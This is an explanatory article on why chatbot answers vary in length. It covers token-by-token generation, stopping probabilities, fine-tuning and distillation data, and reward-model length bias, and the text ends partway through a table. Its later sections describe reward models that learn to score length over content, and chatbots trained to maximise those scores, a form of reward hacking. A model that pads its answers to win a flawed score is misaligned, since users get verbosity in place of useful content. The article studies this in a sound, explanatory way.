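# What determines the length and detail of chatbot answers

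## What the length of an answer means, and what acts on it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, computer programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Given the same question, one chatbot may reply in a line and another in a page, and a new version often writes noticeably more or less than the previous one. These differences come from how companies train and test the models, what the models cost to run, and the instructions the models receive along with the question.

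Take the question of how long to boil an egg. A short answer would be "About ten minutes for a hard yolk, seven for soft." That is ten words, and it is right. Omni Calculator, a website of everyday calculators, gives 9 minutes 57 seconds for hard and 6 minutes 44 seconds for soft, for a 57-gram egg that goes from the fridge into boiling water at sea level. (On another page Omni Calculator gives 9 minutes 29 seconds for what seems to be the same hard egg, which is a fair reason to say "about".) Here is an invented answer of 204 words to the same question, in a style that most chatbot users will recognise:

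> Great question! Boiling an egg is simple, but the exact time depends on a few factors.
>
> For a medium egg straight from the fridge, lowered into boiling water, allow about 7 minutes for a soft yolk and 10 minutes for a hard one.
>
> A larger egg needs a little longer, and an egg at room temperature a little less. If you live high in the mountains, add a minute or two, because water boils at a lower temperature there. Start the timer when the egg goes into the water.
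>
> Please note that stoves and pans vary, so your results may differ. Eggs with a runny yolk may carry a risk of illness, especially for young children, older people and anyone who is pregnant. Always take care with boiling water.
>
> In summary, boil a medium egg from the fridge for about 7 minutes if you like the yolk soft, or about 10 minutes if you like it hard, and adjust the time for size, starting temperature and altitude.
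>
> Would you like tips on peeling, a recipe for egg salad, or a chart of times for different sizes? Just let me know how you like your eggs, and I can give you a more exact time!

The second paragraph answers the question as fully as the short answer does, in 27 words. The next 46 words add useful detail, which matters a good deal to some cooks. According to the recipe site RecipeTin Eats, eight minutes gives a hard yolk if the egg starts at room temperature and a soft one if it starts cold. In the Bolivian city of El Alto, 4,150 metres up, water boils at 85.9 °C and a soft-boiled egg takes about two minutes longer, by Omni Calculator's figures. The other 131 words are an opening pleasantry, 40 words of caveats, 38 of repetition and 37 offering further help.

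Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) sorted real answers in much the same way in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*. They identified six kinds of content by reading 300 answers, then labelled 500 more, from ten models, on mostly factual questions. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, helpful additions 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanations 11.5%, and pleasantries and offers of help 5%. Repetition made up only the remaining couple of per cent, and the two annotators disagreed about it most. Much of the irrelevant text came from the Phi-3 and Llama 3 models. The categories still work, but the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots because all ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

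### Length, comprehensiveness and verbosity

*Length* is the amount of text, counted in characters, words or *tokens*. Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes, and they can be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the average English token as about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so the two egg answers come to roughly 13 and 270 tokens. Models divide text differently, and the ratio changes with the language, so token counts are only roughly comparable across models.

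*Comprehensiveness* is how much of the relevant content an answer covers, whatever its length. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of relevant facts in the answer divided by the total number of relevant facts, included and missing. Suppose there are six relevant facts about the egg: the soft time, the hard time, the effects of size, starting temperature and altitude, and when to start the timer. The short answer covers two and scores 0.33, while the long answer covers all six and scores 1. The long answer would still score 1 if it were cut to its second and third paragraphs, which total 73 words.

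One weakness of the fraction is that it counts every relevant fact equally. In the egg example, an answer with the four adjustments and neither of the times would look thorough and score 0.67, twice as much as the short answer, without telling the reader how long to boil an egg. The fraction also requires a list of the relevant facts. Dejl and colleagues regard a definitive list as practically impossible, so they measure an answer against a set of background texts. They gave five models three such texts for each of 500 questions from a Reddit forum and told the models to be comprehensive. One way of extracting the facts produced average scores of 0.66 to 0.71, and another produced 0.73 to 0.83 for the same answers.

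In medicine, the main danger can be that an answer leaves out the most important point. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases from real consultations between general physicians and specialists. Following a system's advice could have led to severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. But *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports that the balance between omissions and wrong decisions varied by task. Models left out 33.4% of the decisions in the initial work-up of cancer patients and got 0.3% wrong, whereas in staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread, they left out 3.1% and got 48.2%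 wrong. Completeness and correctness therefore need to be checked separately, and a word count can't check either.

The main point of an answer can also come late. In about 19% of the answers that Poddar and colleagues annotated, the core answer did not come at the beginning, mostly because a pleasantry came first.

*Verbosity* is length beyond what the content and the reader's need call for, and it is hard to measure. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to rate the verbosity of answers, defined as the text used "relative to what was needed", from 0 to 4. An earlier version of the prompt asked about directness and thoroughness, which are matters of quality, and produced one correct rating out of ten. The improved scale still partly measures plain length, because a rating of 1 means a few sentences at most, and a long answer would struggle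 to earn it even if the question needed one. A sounder method compares each answer with a *minimal sufficient answer*, which *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) defines as the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user.

### Why no single length is right

No fixed length suits every answer, because the detail needed varies, first of all with the question. Poddar and colleagues used five sets of questions with reference answers, most of them written by people. The references averaged 4 tokens for questions about tweets, 7 for questions about the plots of novels, 27 for questions typed into Google and 68 for a mixed set of instructions. That is a seventeenfold range, even among tasks chosen because short answers suit them. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) applied a uniform target of about 200 words, which cramped answers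 to broad or many-part questions and needlessly lengthened some short ones. For the same reason, developers recommend different lengths for different questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests at most two sentences for a yes-or-no question with a brief explanation, three to six sentences for a typical answer, and a different layout, starting with a short overview, for complex tasks.

Which details are useful also depends on the reader. A cook in El Alto needs the remark about altitude, but it is padding for a cook in Amsterdam. The caveat about runny yolks is boilerplate for most people but the most valuable sentence in the answer for someone who is pregnant. The model usually lacks information about which of them is asking. Poddar and colleagues accept that the ideal length is subjective and argue for a short default, since anyone who wants more can ask for it. That is reasonable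 for a question about eggs, but it works less well when readers do not know what they are missing, as a patient may not.

The medium also matters. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gave style guidance for bullet points, code snippets and voice conversations. On a screen, a reader can stop at the second paragraph of the long egg answer. The same answer takes about 80 seconds to read aloud at an ordinary 150 words a minute, and the listener has to hear the pleasantry before the cooking time.

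### How a model writes, and which text counts as the answer

A model writes token by token. At each step it processes the instructions, the question and its own answer so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The answer ends when the software picks a special end-of-turn token or when the text reaches a limit that the developer has set. No step in this loop sets a length in advance. The short egg answer is ten words long because the software picked the end-of-turn token after "soft" and a full stop. If it had picked the first token of a new sentence instead, the answer would have continued, perhaps to discuss altitude.

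The loop also produces text that is not part of the answer, and claims about length often don't separate the two. The *visible answer* is the text the user sees as the reply. *Reasoning tokens* are text in which the model works through a problem before answering, and companies often hide them or replace them with a summary. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the text format of its gpt-oss models gives an example in which the model is asked what 2 + 2 is. The model first notes that this is simple arithmetic, then gives the answer. The output is 36 tokens long: 18 of reasoning, 8 of visible answer, and 10 that mark where each part begins and ends.

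Reasoning makes up a larger share of the output on harder problems. A sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the user would see at most 162 tokens, or around 120 words. The customer pays for all 1,186. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, warns that the number of tokens billed does not match the number visible.

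A model that uses tools, meaning outside programs such as a web search or a file editor, may also write short notes to the user between tool calls about what it has just found and what it will do next. The user can see these notes, but they are not the reply, and developers treat their length separately. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instructions for Claude Code, its coding assistant, at one point limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 (unless the task needed more). Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* gives separate advice for replies, progress notes and documents that the model saves as files, all of which tend to be longer than with earlier Opus models.

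Counting reasoning tokens as part of the answer can change a finding severalfold. On questions from Google searches, Poddar and colleagues measured an average of 760 tokens from a reasoning model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, about 28 times the 27 tokens in the reference answers. But 73% of the model's tokens were reasoning, and without them the ratio falls to between seven and eight. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a finding from the research organisation Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions has grown about 2.2 times a year for ordinary models and 5 times a year for reasoning models. Since reasoning can make up most of a reasoning model's output, a fivefold rise need not give users any more to read.

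### What acts on length

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so anything that changes the answer's length must change the model's weights (the internal numbers it uses to compute token probabilities), change the text it processes before it writes, or cut the answer off.

Training changes the model's weights in stages. In *pretraining*, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, where advice on boiling eggs may be a one-line forum reply or a long recipe page. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train it to imitate example answers, and it picks up their typical length as well as their tone. In *preference training*, people or other models judge which of several answers is better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If the judges tend to prefer longer answers, the model will tend to write them. Finally,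 in *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems whose results a computer can verify, and training makes the kind of writing that led to correct results more likely. This stage mainly affects the reasoning tokens.

There is some evidence that these stages matter more than model size. Poddar and colleagues found that large and small models from one family mixed core answer, explanation and padding in similar proportions, which suggests that the proportions come from their shared training.

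After training, the weights stay fixed, and the remaining influences act on one conversation or one product at a time. A company that builds on a model writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that precede the conversation and may ask for brevity. The user can ask for one sentence or for everything about a topic. If the two conflict, the gpt-oss models are supposed to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. OpenAI also offers developers one setting for how detailed the visible answer should be and another for how much the model reasons first. It has no setting for minimum length, so developers have to request one in written instructions.

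An *output cap* is a hard limit on the number of tokens. It cuts the model off at the limit but doesn't make it write more concisely. A reasoning model can reach the cap before it starts the visible answer, in which case the customer pays for the reasoning and receives no text.

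## How a model learns when to stop

At every step, the model assigns a probability to the end-of-turn token, which the user never sees, as it does to "egg", "the" and more than a hundred thousand other tokens. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, represents stopping as blank padding with a probability of 1 at every later position.

The length of an answer therefore comes out of a long series of small chances. Write p₁ for the probability of the end-of-turn token at the first step, p₂ for its probability at the second, and so on. An answer stops at exactly step n if the software passes over the end-of-turn token n − 1 times and then picks it:

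P(n) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ₋₁) × pₙ

Suppose, to simplify, that the chance of stopping is 0.5% at every step. The average length is then 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200 tokens. Lowering the chance by a quarter of a percentage point, to 0.25%, doubles the average length to 400. Individual answers vary widely around the average. At 0.5%, about one in ten ends within 20 tokens and one in twenty runs past 600. The most likely single outcome is an empty answer, because stopping at any later step requires not having stopped before.

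In real models, the chance of stopping depends on the text. Halfway through "seven for soft" it is close to zero, and after the full stop it may be large. A more realistic calculation puts all the stopping at the ends of sentences. If sentences average 20 tokens and each has a one in ten chance of being the last, the mean length is again 200 tokens. A one in twenty chance gives 400. The chance of stopping depends just as much on the request. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes two training examples built on restaurant-style reviews. The first asks for a positive review, and the answer is a whole review. The second supplies a review and asks for its sentiment, and the answer is the single word "positive". After that word, the end-of-turn token should be almost certain in the second example and almost impossible in the first.

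Without training a model, developers can still change the chance that it stops at a given point. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) tests software that raises the end-of-turn token's score once an answer is long enough and the model is uncertain about the next token. If the software otherwise always picks the most likely token, the answer matches the original word for word but stops earlier. In the tested setting, the answer ended at the first sufficiently uncertain step after roughly token 380, regardless of what it had covered, so a model still needs training to learn where an answer is complete.

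### What the example answers teach

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a request, an answer and an end-of-turn token. At every position, training adjusts the weights to make the token that comes next in the example more probable and all other tokens less probable. The short egg answer is about 13 tokens long, so training on it makes the end-of-turn token less probable at about 13 positions and more probable at one, right after the answer ends.

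If the model could learn only one constant probability of stopping at each token, the best fit to the examples would be the number of end-of-turn tokens divided by the total number of tokens. That probability would be 0.5% for examples averaging 200 tokens and 0.25% for examples averaging 400. A real model learns how the probability varies with the request and the text so far, but the lengths of the examples still affect when it stops.

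Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, showed how strong that pull can be in earlier language models. They trained some networks to predict an end token and others without one, then forced both kinds to continue to the correct length. On a bracket-closing task, the networks trained without an end token could handle sequences ten times longer than any in training. The networks trained with an end token did much worse, partly because they had organised their internal states by position in the sequence, which was little use at positions beyond those in training.

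Training on short examples doesn't always produce short answers. Poddar and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, one of the wordiest models in their comparison, on human-written answers, and its answers became about 1.25 times longer relative to the references. They suspect that the fine-tuning was too small to override pretraining, or that it damaged the model's stopping mechanism.

Such damage is easy to cause, because a model may have more than one way to stop. Pretraining commonly uses one token to end a document, and chat training uses another to end a message. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a training method in which the two tokens can conflict. A small Qwen3 model that had only been pretrained wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a larger, chat-trained Qwen3 model scored every token. Training made the small model more likely to produce a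 token if the larger model had given it a higher probability than the small one had, and less likely otherwise.

The small model ended its solutions with the end-of-document token. The larger model put its stopping probability on the end-of-message token instead, so training penalised the small model each time it stopped. The small model's probability of stopping at the end of a solution fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. It couldn't learn to use the end-of-message token, because it gave that token a probability of about one in a hundred billion and so practically never wrote it. Many solutions reached the right result early and then repeated themselves, in severe cases up to the limit of 7,168 tokens.

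Telling the software to accept both tokens did not help, but adding their probabilities together during training, so that either token counted as stopping, largely did. Yang and colleagues also followed K2-Horizon, a model with published versions from each stage of training, and found that most of the switch between end tokens came before supervised fine-tuning, in a stage called midtraining. So a model's stopping habits don't come only from the example answers. Even the corrected method leaves something unexplained, since answers became much longer again late in one K2-Horizon run.

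### Habits passed from model to model

Many example answers come from other models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, describes distillation, the common practice of training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. This also trains the smaller model to imitate the stronger one's usual answer length.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) measured this by training LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, on a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. Before the training, the lengths of LLaMA's answers were almost unrelated to the lengths of ChatGPT's answers to the same questions (a correlation of −0.11). After training on 150 million tokens of conversations, the correlation was 0.62, close to the 0.67 between two separate ChatGPT answers. When ChatGPT used a list, the trained model also used one 81% of the time, up from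 13%. The model learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. On factual questions, the larger LLaMA model's score fell from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

Recent results are consistent with this. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that models trained on another model's output reproduce its characteristic sentence patterns clearly enough to identify it, though the study measured syntax, not length. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, describes adding long reasoning examples to the training data of an ordinary chat model. The model's scores on science and mathematics tests rose, but its answers also began to include self-talk, long reflections and backtracking, which its developers considered unnatural in a general-purpose chatbot.

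### Training on the longest examples

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, found that training on long examples had a better result than the padding a developer might expect from a model that follows its examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. For comparison, they fine-tuned separate copies on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 scored highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had selected or written by hand.

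On 1,030 new instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the longest examples beat the LIMA model in 46.3% of cases and lost in 28.3%, with the rest tied. People told to ignore length chose the model trained on the longest examples over the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons.

The training did lengthen the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of test instructions, the average length was 586 for the model trained on all of Alpaca and 1,810 for the one trained on its thousand longest examples. Part of the increase came from answers that failed to stop before reaching the output cap. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the cap from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the average rose to 2,290, and a higher cap can only lengthen answers that would have hit the lower one.

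Even here, example length doesn't fully determine answer length. LIMA's answers are more than twice as long as those in the longest thousand, yet the two models wrote answers of similar length. Extra text alone doesn't explain GPT-4's preference either. Zhao and colleagues blocked the end token until after the 150th token in two of the rival models, which made their answers similar in length, and GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on long examples. That test is somewhat unfair, since a model forced to continue past its natural ending is likely to ramble. But the preference also held in a gentler test, with a different base model, in which the prompts asked for more paragraphs or fewer words.

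Later work has extended and limited the finding. *Select2Reason* (2025) reports that models trained on the longest reasoning examples outperform those trained on medium or short ones. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) found that longer outputs were associated with higher accuracy on two training sets but not on a third, where standard fine-tuning produced the longest outputs but was much less accurate than other methods. Length seems to be an easy way to find examples with substantial content, but it works less well when the length comes from repetition or a wordy style.

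### How long a model can write

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of up to 30,000 words. None wrote more than about 2,000 words, although the models could read far longer texts and weren't reaching their output limits. To find out why, the researchers trained GLM-4-9B on three versions of a set of 180,000 example answers, each with a different maximum answer length.

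| Longest example kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last step added some 3,400 answers, under 2% of the data, and doubled how much the model could write. Bai and colleagues then had GPT-4o plan long texts and write them paragraph by paragraph, which produced 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Also training on these raised the maximum to between 10,000 and 20,000 words. For requests of under 500 words, the model followed the requested length as closely as before, so the new examples had changed its chances of stopping mainly where a request called for a long text.

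In another test, Bai and colleagues took 6,000 long passages from pretraining data and had a model write a request for each. Training on these pairs did not make the model's outputs longer, perhaps because the passages were messy and the requests were unlike those of real users.

Data generated by existing models can break the ceiling, contrary to what *LongWriter* concludes. *Language Models can Self-Lengthen to Generate Long Texts* (2024) describes a model that repeatedly extended its own texts and trained on the results. The average length of its texts rose from about 1,000 words to about 8,000 in three rounds. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used no long example answers. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, scoring each of its attempts partly on length. For a 3,000-word essay, anything from 2,700 to 3,300 words earned full marks for length, and 1,350 words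 earned half. The model learned to write at great length, and judges preferred its texts to those of models fine-tuned on long example answers.

The 2,000-word ceiling no longer holds. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, the averages for fifteen recent models ranged from 2,090 to 4,701 words per brief, and one brief from DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran to 8,141. Models' difficulty writing to a requested length lasted longer. In *LongWeave* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 2,959 tokens when asked for 4,000 and 2,948 when asked for 8,000.

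### Whether the model has a length in mind

A model has a rough internal estimate of an answer's length before it writes the first word. It computes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, as it works out its next-token probabilities. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained *probes*, which are small separate programs, to predict answer length from the hidden states at the end of the question. The predictions were good for chat-trained models and weaker for the same models before that training, which fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches models how long their answers should be.

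Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, predicted answer length with a simpler probe that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. On school mathematics problems, its predictions for Llama-3.1-8B were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. Some of that error is unavoidable, because repeated answers to the same question typically differed from their median by 30 to 35 tokens. But about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median could be achieved using only the question's wording and length.

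The probe's estimate changes as the model writes. In Qwen3-4B it jumped by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, and hardly changed at comparable points elsewhere. The probe may simply be reacting to the word. A more informative experiment altered Llama's hidden states along the direction the probe had found, which changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. Merzouk and colleagues still avoid the word "plan". They tested this on one model and one set of problems, without trying random directions for comparison, and even if a direction can control length, the model may not normally use it.

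The evidence is more direct when the user asks for a particular length. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies "countdown" components that track how many words remain in a sentence of a requested length. The model studied was nearly exact for sentences of up to ten words, but its typical error grew to almost four words when the request was for 24.

How far ahead a model plans probably depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found such variation in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They also found that predictions relied mostly on recent computations. An estimate of the answer's length is much easier to see in DiffusionGemma, which drafts all positions of an answer together, refines them over several passes and fills the unused positions with padding. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the padding gives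 a good estimate of the final length before the model has settled on the words.

Ordinary chatbots are generally poor at predicting how long their answers will be. When Dong and colleagues asked models to do this, the base models' guesses had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat-trained models did only slightly better.

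## Why reward models come to prefer longer answers

Preference training needs only a rater's choice between two answers for each request, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs a written example. Raters can't read every answer a chatbot writes during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices and score answers in their place.

### From a choice to a score

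Suppose a rater sees the short and long egg answers and clicks on the long one. The record contains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason or how close the decision was.

A reward model is usually a language model with a changed last layer. Instead of a probability for every possible next token, it produces one number for the whole answer. To train it on clicks, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, then:

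P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, two points 88%, and three points 95%. For each record, training computes the formula's probability for the rater's actual choice, then adjusts the reward model's weights to raise it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is much larger for a confident wrong prediction than for a less confident one.

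In this formula, a mild preference for length becomes a strong one when one answer is much longer than the other. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when it is twice as long. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the score difference is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If every further doubling has the same effect, an answer four times as long leads by 0.81 and wins 69% of the time, and one 16 times as long leads by 1.62 and wins about 84% of the time. The long egg answer has about 20 times as many words as the short one, so length alone would give it about an 85% chance of winning.

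The raters in this example may never have seen one answer sixteen times as long as another, so the 84% is an extrapolation from much smaller differences. Using a reward model to choose between answers also reduces variety. Raters who prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time still pick the shorter one 40% of the time, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will always keep the longer one.

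### Why a rater might pick the longer answer

The most obvious reason is that longer answers often contain more information. A rater who cooks at altitude has good reason to choose a longer answer about cooking eggs if it covers altitude. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), one of the first detailed studies of length in preference training, accepts that rewarding length may be legitimate because longer answers may be more informative.

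Another reason is that content is hard to check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, points out that raters often struggle to evaluate complex answers and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. A rater comparing two explanations of a tax rule may not know the rule, but can easily see which explanation is longer. Raters may also take length as a sign of effort, as they would in a colleague's reply, although it is a poor sign of effort in a chatbot's. These explanations are all plausible, but the experiments so far have mostly measured which answers raters choose, not why.

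Only some of this preference is bias, because raters should reward useful detail. *Length bias* is a preference for longer or shorter answers regardless of their quality. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark that defines it this way and tests separately for a preference for needless detail or repetition.

Preference data are a poor guide to whether answers are chosen for their content or their length. If the longer answer in most pairs also has more content, a reward model that scores content and one that scores length will predict nearly the same choices, so training can produce either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that many different reward functions explain the same set of choices, and collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't settle which is right.

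A reward model has to compress accuracy, relevance, tone, concision and many other qualities into a single number. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this compression best preserves the qualities that are easiest to represent. Length is among the easiest, which may explain why reward models come to prefer longer answers. Experiments from 2023 fit this hypothesis fairly well.

### The first measurements

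Singhal and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-7B on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, human raters compared long answers to open-ended questions. The Stack Exchange pairs came from a forum for technical questions, where the answer with more upvotes counted as the better one. RLCD is a set of synthetic conversations. A language model wrote both answers, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful, and nobody chose between them.

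| Preference data | Pairs | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 100,000 | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Accuracy here is how often the reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score. The researchers calculated the correlation between length and score across eight answers to the same request, then averaged it over many requests.

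The preference data favors longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlate strongly with length. The correlation is largest for WebGPT, even though its data favors longer answers the least. One likely reason is that the reward model learned little else from that data. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time, and the trained model was only about six percentage points more accurate.

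If reward models prefer longer answers because the preference data favors them, balancing the data should remove the bias. Singhal and colleagues tested this by discarding pairs until the longer answer won half the time at every size of length difference. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. The Stack Exchange model had a correlation of −0.09 and an accuracy of 61.9%, so a reward model can learn something besides length. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, which was still 0.62.

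To see why the bias could survive balancing, the researchers tracked each training pair over repeated passes through the data and recorded how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the other one. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, meaning that the model had learned almost nothing from them. When the gap was large in either direction, the model had usually given the longer answer the higher score, whether or not it was the preferred one. Much of what the model learned may have come from a small number of easy pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one.

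Training only on the harder pairs reduced the correlations to 0.67, 0.31 and 0.57, but it also lowered accuracy on all three data sets. Another method, not designed to address length, worked better. The researchers added pairs in which an answer that had lost on its own question counted as better than a winning answer to a different question. For a question about eggs, for example, a losing answer about eggs would beat a winning answer about tax, however long the tax answer was. The reward model therefore had to take the question into account. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy.

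Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same tendency in Anthropic data in which raters compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model trained on this data, longer answers tended to score higher. The relationship was much weaker than in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the underlying model. Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder, because it is correlated with an answer's content and raters may also prefer it for its own sake. A reward model can then do well on test pairs from the same source by learning to favor length, and the mistake only becomes visible when a chatbot starts writing answers to maximize the reward model's score.

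To correct for length bias, the researchers train two reward models together. The main one has seven billion weights. The other has 560 million, learns in larger steps and receives input with random noise added, which should limit it to crude patterns such as length. Training fits the two models' combined output to the raters' choices, which reduces the pressure on the main model to learn whatever the small one already explains. The researchers discard the small model after training.

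The correction helped modestly. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for reward models based on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for those based on LLaMA. In one setup, a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model wrote answers about 15% shorter than one trained with the ordinary reward model, and it won 57.5% of direct comparisons judged by people, counting each tie as half a win. The method never measures length, so the small model may have learned some other crude pattern instead. Shen and colleagues say that the method reduces the bias without necessarily eliminating it, and that people evaluated only a limited number of answers.

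### Adding words to an answer

A correlation between length and reward doesn't show whether a reward model scores longer answers higher for their length or for their content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two by changing one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's opinions, or vagueness.

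To test the effect of length, the researchers took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to make it longer without changing anything else, and rewrote the longer version to make it shorter again. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other, a sensible precaution because a reward model might otherwise react to the traces that any rewriting leaves. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers also ran the same pairs through four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a large public collection.

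The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time on average, but people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. Both the models and people strongly favoured list formatting, and their choices mostly agreed. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

The reward models' preference for longer versions doesn't seem to come simply from the raters' choices. In ordinary pairs, such as those in WebGPT, people chose the longer answer slightly more often than not. In the rewritten pairs, where the extra words were supposed to add nothing, they chose the shorter one about two times in three. This would fit if people mainly want the content that usually comes with length, while reward models learn to score the length itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500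 pairs from the models' own training data and found that human choices there were related to length in about the same way as in the rewritten pairs.

Still, the human result is shakier than the percentages suggest. The raters agreed with each other less about length than about any other feature. The agreement rate was 71.9%, on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, which works out at a unanimous vote on only about one pair in six. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous on one pair in four. (The raters could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer.)

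The rewriting also changed more than the length of the answers. In the paper's sample pair, the short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, at least 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, all in one laborious sentence. It has more information and more jargon, and raters who rejected it may have been objecting to the prose rather than the length.

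Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models to reduce this bias. They had GPT-4o pad the rejected answers in existing preference pairs and kept those answers labeled as worse. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the reward models chose the longer version about 45% of the time, which is closer to the human figure. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. It is unclear whether they got better at telling which long answers people would reject. They disagreed with the human majority 3.4 percentage points less often than before, but with so few test pairs the true change could be anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 11.

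### Reward models that mark length down

The usual description of reward models has changed little since 2023. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, says that they often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful the answers are. "Often" is a fair qualifier, because several recent reward models wrongly favor short answers on at least one kind of question.

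In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Mathematics suits this test because a solution can be made longer or shorter and still be correct. The researchers had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. They told the same model to make the correct solution at least two to three times longer without changing the result. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the original correct ones 171 and the lengthened correct ones 477.

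Each reward model scored the incorrect solution against the concise correct one and against the verbose correct one. If length made no difference, the correct solution would score higher equally often in both cases.

| Reward model | Picks the correct solution when it is concise | Picks the correct solution when it is verbose |
|---|---|---|
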